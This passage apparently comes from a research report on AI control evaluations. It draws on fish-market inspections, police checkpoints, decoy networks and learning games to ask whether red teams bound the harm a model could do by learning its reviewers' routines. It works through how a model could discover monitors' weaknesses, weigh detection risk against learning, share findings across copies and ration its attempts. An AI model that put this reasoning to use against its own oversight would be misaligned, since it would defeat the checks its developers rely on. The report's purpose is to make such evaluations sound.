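In their simulations, the best strategy depends heavily on such beliefs. Given what these drivers believed, police with 20 checkpoints to use should spread them over 100 days and hold 60% of them away from the main road. If drivers already understood how such campaigns worked, the police should hold all 20 within 20 days, 90% of them on the main road. A consultant who knew the police's resources and every road in the district, but not what the drivers believed, could easily have recommended the wrong campaign.

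### What an informed tester could have foreseen

Both groups of researchers expected people to learn and designed their experiments to measure it. An earlier version of *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2019) cites a model by the economist Deniz Okat in which every audit gives the person audited a chance to study the auditor's methods, so an auditor may deter more fraud by auditing less often. A competent red team could have predicted from this model that vendors would look for weaknesses in the inspections and find them faster if inspectors came more often.

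It would have been much harder to predict which weaknesses the vendors would find. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak say they had not anticipated that vendors would claim their fish was frozen. They learned of it from the mystery shoppers, early enough to collect systematic data. In their analysis plan, they said they would track vendors' reactions but didn't mention freezing. They also didn't specify the tests of their learning model, so some of the agreement between the model and the data may be due to hindsight. The public registration, *Enforcement and Information Interventions to Protect Chilean Hake Fish* (Gonzalez and Mobarak, 2015), describes only the two broad measures, penalties for vendors and information for consumers.

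The checkpoint experiment has no comparable record of the researchers' predictions. Banerjee (2017) registered it about six years after the fieldwork, also under the title *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. The researchers built their detailed model of drivers' beliefs after seeing the data, so its explanation for the quiet second road isn't a confirmed prediction.

But a detail that surprises researchers may be common knowledge among people who work there. *Hake Fishing Ban to Come into Force*, a short trade-press notice by Towers, mentions that many Chilean traders stock up before the ban and keep the fish frozen. Inspectors presumably knew this, which would have made the vendors' excuse plausible. A tester who had spent a few days at the markets, or asked inspectors which excuses they accepted, might well have thought of that excuse. Evaluators of an AI system could likewise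 interview the reviewers before the test and ask which rules they bend when busy.

When evaluators can foresee the kind of weakness but not the detail, they can let the testers choose the detail. In the weekday example, evaluators might expect reviewers to be overloaded on some day without knowing which, and could let the testers pick the day. The testers would report a success rate of 60%, which is right for a deployed model that finds the real overloaded day, whichever day it is. But the evaluators would still have to guess how careless an overloaded reviewer gets. If the true rate were 90%, the reported 60% would be too low.

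Such a test can't include weaknesses that nobody has imagined. To find them, a developer could keep testers in the workplace after launch, where both they and the deployed model could observe the same routines developing. The developer would also need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the ordinary reviewers, just as the mystery shoppers' reports didn't depend on the inspectors.

### From vendors to AI models

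Neither experiment tested the bounding argument directly, because neither compared the learners with a group of fully informed rule-breakers. A red team that knew the predictable schedule could have sold hake on the uninspected days from the start, and vendors who worked out the schedule would only have matched it. The poor results of predictable inspections are therefore a good reason to randomise, but they aren't evidence against the bounding argument. The inspectors' leniency towards frozen fish does count against it, at least for testers who know only the written rules, because those rules forbade frozen hake too.

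The sales figures reflect both what vendors could get away with and what they were willing to risk. Many stopped selling hake and could sell other fish instead. A control evaluation assumes that the model will keep looking for a way to do harm, so the 19-point fall under unpredictable inspections is a poor guide to how well such inspections would stop a determined attacker. The results for drivers are a poor guide for the same reason, since drivers could stay at home.

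A vendor whom the inspectors caught paid a fine and could use what he or she had learned at the next market. A model that a company shuts down at the first alarm cannot try again, though it could still learn the reviewers' routines during honest work. Some news of the inspections seems to have spread between markets. In comparison markets within ten kilometres of an inspected circuit, 4% of vendors hid or froze hake, and in those farther away none did. Copies of a model may share what they learn much more thoroughly than vendors do.

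How quickly the vendors in Chile learned is an especially weak basis for forecasting how quickly an AI would. The vendors needed several visits over a month, but they already knew their trade and could watch the inspectors at work. A model might go through far more reviews in a day than a vendor sees inspections in a year, but get back only an approval or rejection from each. How fast it learned would depend partly on its ability and partly on how much of the reviewers' behaviour the company let it see.

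## When a learning attacker does more harm than an informed one, and when less

The bounding argument depends on the red team pursuing the harm that the evaluation measures. The hake vendors in Chile wanted to make money without paying fines, and the amount of illegal fish they sold was a by-product. If a red team weighs the harm against the penalty for being caught, as a vendor would, better information can lead it to do less harm.

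Let U be an attacker's own payoff and H the harm that the evaluation measures. Against a fixed protocol, extra knowledge can't lower the best average U an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can ignore that knowledge. But if the attacker maximises U, H may rise or fall as it learns.

### A vendor who knows too much to sell

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak built a mathematical model of a vendor to explain the results of their fish-market experiment. In their simulations, a vendor's gain from selling hake is equally likely to be anything between 0.5 and 1.5. Inspectors come on half the days, and the fine is 18. The vendor can spend 0.1 to try to evade the fine, for example by hiding the fish, and with enough experience this works in up to 70% of inspections.

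A vendor who knows all this never sells. Selling openly costs an average of 0.5 × 18 = 9 in fines. With the best possible evasion, the average cost is 0.5 × 0.3 × 18 + 0.1 = 2.8, which is still more than any vendor can gain.

A vendor new to the inspections first guesses that inspectors come on 5% of days, and has not yet learned how to evade them. It expects to pay 0.05 × 18, or 0.9, so it sells in the 60% of cases where its gain is higher. These sales are a mistake, because they bring in 1.2 on average and cost 9. The informed vendor is better off, as the theory requires, and also does less harm.

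In the simulations, a learning vendor's sales, and so the harm, drop at first, rise again as the vendor gets better at evasion, and finally settle at the informed level. The timing depends on how firmly the vendor holds its first guess. In the table, this guess carries as much weight as 40 days of observation, and inspectors come every second day.

| Days so far | Inspections so far | Vendor's estimate of the inspection rate | Cases in which it sells |
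|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 2 | 9% | 0% |
| 16 | 8 | 18% | 40% |
| 40 | 20 | 28% | 0% |

After 16 days, the vendor can avoid most fines but still thinks inspections are much rarer than they are, so it starts selling again.

Learning can also make a cautious attacker more harmful. Suppose inspectors come on only 2% of days and the vendor's first guess is 10%. The vendor expects to pay 1.8, so it doesn't sell. Once it learns that the average cost is actually 0.36, it sells every day.

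### Why testers should maximise the harm

A red team that imitated the informed vendor would report no illegal sales. That forecast would be accurate for informed vendors but far too low for those still learning. A red team told to sell as much hake as possible, whatever the fines, would sell every day, which is the most any vendor could do.

Nobody knows how much weight a deployed model would give to avoiding detection. Testers who maximise harm don't need to guess, because the most harmful strategy does at least as much harm as whichever strategy the model's goals lead it to follow.

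Such testers will still be careful when care leads to more harm. Suppose a crude act does five units of harm and has a 50% risk of detection, while a subtle one does one unit and has a 5% risk. The company shuts the model down as soon as it detects an act of either kind, but that act's harm is already done. In a deployment of five actions, crude acts do 9.7 units of harm on average and subtle ones 4.5. In a deployment of 100 actions, crude acts do 10 and subtle ones about 20. The testers would therefore choose subtle acts in the longer deployment without anyone telling them to be careful. If the evaluators also deducted points for getting caught, the testers might settle for a less harmful attack, and the result would no longer be an upper bound.

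An attacker that isn't trying to maximize the defender's losses can also do more harm when it knows less. In an example adapted from Blum and colleagues, an attacker gains equally from getting into either of two sites, and a guard can cover only one at a time. The defender gains 1 by catching the attacker at the first site, loses 1 if the attacker gets into the second, and is unaffected by the other outcomes. Suppose the guard covers the second site 51% of the time and the first 49%. A fully informed attacker always goes to the first site because it is slightly less likely to be caught there, and the defender gains 0.49 per attack on average. An attacker that has watched the guard only a few times can't detect such a small difference and goes to the second site about half the time, which reduces the defender's average gain to about zero.

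### Professional testers who knew about decoys

Knowledge can also change how skilled testers work. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed an experiment in which 123 professional red teamers each spent a day attacking a copy of a simulated company network. Each copy had 50 real computers, and about half of the copies also had 50 decoys, imitation computers that raised an alert when contacted. The researchers told about half of the testers that there might be deception on the network.

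One measure of the testers' progress was how often monitoring software, run later on the recorded traffic, detected a well-known attack against the real computers. On networks with decoys, it detected the attack an average of 2.9 times for testers who had not been warned and 0.9 times for those who had. On networks without decoys, the average was about 3.8 with or without the warning.

The warning didn't help testers avoid the decoys. Warned testers set off their first decoy alert after about 12 minutes, compared with 21 minutes for the others. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers went looking for the deception, and one tester wrote that they had wasted a lot of time doing so.

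The testers could have ignored the warning, so it can't have lowered the best result they could have achieved, but their actual results were worse. Their goals may be part of the reason. They were told to gather as much information as they could without compromising future operations, which gave them a reason to be careful. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes an earlier trial in which a three-person team read the decoy system's manual before the test. The team avoided detection, but only by working more slowly.

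These exercises were short, and in the larger one no live defenders responded and the testers faced no penalty for being detected. The effect could be quite different in size elsewhere. But evaluators can guard against it with little effort by giving several red teams different amounts of information and using the most harmful result.

### What it costs to find out

If the testers do maximise the harm and find the best attack their knowledge allows, a deployed model facing the same protocol can beat them only by using information they lacked. It first has to get that information, which may be dangerous. If it learns by trying harmful actions, and each trial carries a 5% risk of detection and shutdown, it has a 0.95^50, or 8%, chance of surviving 50 trials. An attacker who already knows what the trials would reveal can skip them. (Copies that share their results could complete the 50 trials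 at an average cost of 2.5 copies.)

Suppose a red team that lacks some fact does f units of harm per action, on average, over a deployment of T actions. A model spends its first n actions on trials, each with a risk r of being shut down, and then uses the fact to do h units per action. Leaving aside the harm done by the trials and any later risk of detection, the model does more harm than the red team if:

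(1 − r)^n × (T − n) × h > T × f

With 1,000 actions and 50 trials at a 5% risk per trial, the fact would have to make each later action about 14 times as harmful as the red team's. At a 1% risk, 1.7 times would be enough. If the model can learn the fact by watching reviewers during honest work, r is zero and each later action would have to be just over 5% more harmful than the red team's.

Even a fairly high risk of being caught may not remove the advantage of learning. In the earlier example, the guards leave the same one of ten warehouses uncovered for 30 nights, and the intruder finds it by trying them in turn. The table shows how the intruder's average number of break-ins changes with the chance of arrest after a failed attempt.

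| Chance of arrest after each failure | Average break-ins in 30 nights |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25.5 |
| 5% | 20.8 |
| 20% | 12.1 |
| 50% | 5.8 |
| 100% | 3.0 |

The learning intruder always commits at least as many break-ins as a red team without feedback, which manages 3, and fewer than a red team that knows which warehouse is uncovered, which manages 30.

Surveillance also delays an attack and may expose the attacker, as An, Kempe and colleagues point out in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*. In their model, each observation lowers the attacker's utility by a fixed amount, and the attacker chooses how many to make by weighing that loss against the value of better information. In their simulations, the defender did better as the loss per observation grew, because the attacker made fewer observations.

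### Steering a predictable learner

A defender who knows how an attacker learns can try to mislead it. In one of An and colleagues' examples, a guard covers one of two sites each day, chosen independently at random. The sites are worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, who watches for a set number of days and then attacks whichever site looks more promising. The guard can hold the attacker's average gain to 0.497 if the attacker watches for one day and to 0.469 if it watches for two, so the second day of watching leaves the attacker worse off.

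This happens because in two days the guard may cover each site once, in which case the attacker sees no difference in protection and picks the more valuable site. The guard can anticipate this by covering that site about 61% of the time. But an attacker who knew this figure would go to the other site and gain 0.60 on average. An informed red team would therefore give a valid bound on the learner and show the defender how much the protocol relies on the attacker's ignorance.

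How well such a protocol works depends on the defender's estimate of how much the attacker has seen. An and colleagues ran simulations with payoffs between −100 and 100 and compared each defender with the best protocol for the attacker's actual number of observations. When the attacker had made only one observation, a defender who had planned for a fully informed attacker fell 49 points short. When the attacker had made ten, that defender fell 26 points short, and one who had planned for a single observation fell 41 points short. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender should assume that the attacker knows the system, so it is unsafe to plan for an attacker who has seen little.

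Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, study a longer game in which one side keeps learning while the other knows how it learns and plans ahead. In this report's terms, the learner is the attacker and the planner is the defender. The learner's regret is how much more it would have gained by playing the best single option in every round. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. Several common no-regret learning rules are also "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the option that would have earned the most in total so far.

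Deng and colleagues compare the defender's result with V, the most it could get per round by committing to one mix of moves and letting the attacker make its best reply. Under mild assumptions, a defender can get almost V against any no-regret learner by repeating a suitable mix until the learner settles on the reply the defender wants. In some games, the defender can get more than V against a mean-based learner. The table shows their example, with one small payoff filled in. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

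| Defender's move | Attacker plays Left | Attacker plays Middle | Attacker plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

In this game V is zero. Now suppose the defender plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500:

1. During the first half, Left is the only option that earns the attacker anything, so the attacker settles on it. The defender gets nothing. By the end of this half, Left would have earned 5 in total, Middle −500 and Right 0.
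2. When the defender switches to Bottom, Left starts losing 1 per round, and its total falls below zero within about six rounds.
3. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but its total starts at −500 and gets back to zero only at the very end. The attacker therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the defender gets 2 each time.

The defender ends up with about 990, or nearly 1 per round. The attacker earns roughly nothing and has almost no regret, because no single option would have earned more over the whole game. An informed attacker would have played Left and then Middle, earning 505, and the defender would have lost 1,000. An AI agent could make the learner's mistake if its notes kept long-run success rates without dates, but it could avoid the mistake by noticing the switch.

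A stricter kind of learner, called a no-swap-regret learner, can't be exploited like this for long. For each option, it checks whether it would have done better to play something else every time it chose that option. The attacker above would fail this test, since playing Middle instead of Right would have earned it about 495 more. Deng and colleagues proved that the defender can't get more than V per round in the long run against a learner that passes. A learner with only two options passes if it has no regret.

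*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the defender's advantage can shrink very slowly, so the protection may take a long time to work. It also notes that games with hidden information or several moves in sequence require stronger conditions than no swap regret. AI control has both features, so a model that passed the test might still be open to steering.

Deng and colleagues also proved that steering brings no lasting benefit in a constant-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other loses, even if the learner only has no regret in the ordinary sense. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) shows that in zero-sum games the defender's total can exceed the value of the game by at most the learner's regret, and that reaching this limit requires exploiting the learner's particular rule. If a model's goal is exactly the harm its developer wants to prevent, the two are in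 a game of this kind. Over a long deployment, the developer therefore can't rely on steering to hold such a model back if it learns reasonably well. Steering can achieve more when the model has a different goal, but the developer is unlikely to know what that goal is.

Limits on the number of attempts may be more useful. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) explains that a learner with a limited budget for the whole game cannot guarantee low regret against every sequence of moves, because it has to decide whether to spend now or save for later. A model that can set off only three alarms before shutdown faces a similar choice. If it uses its attempts early, it may have none left when a much better opportunity comes, and if it waits, that opportunity may never come. An informed attacker who knew when the good opportunities would arise could save its attempts for them.
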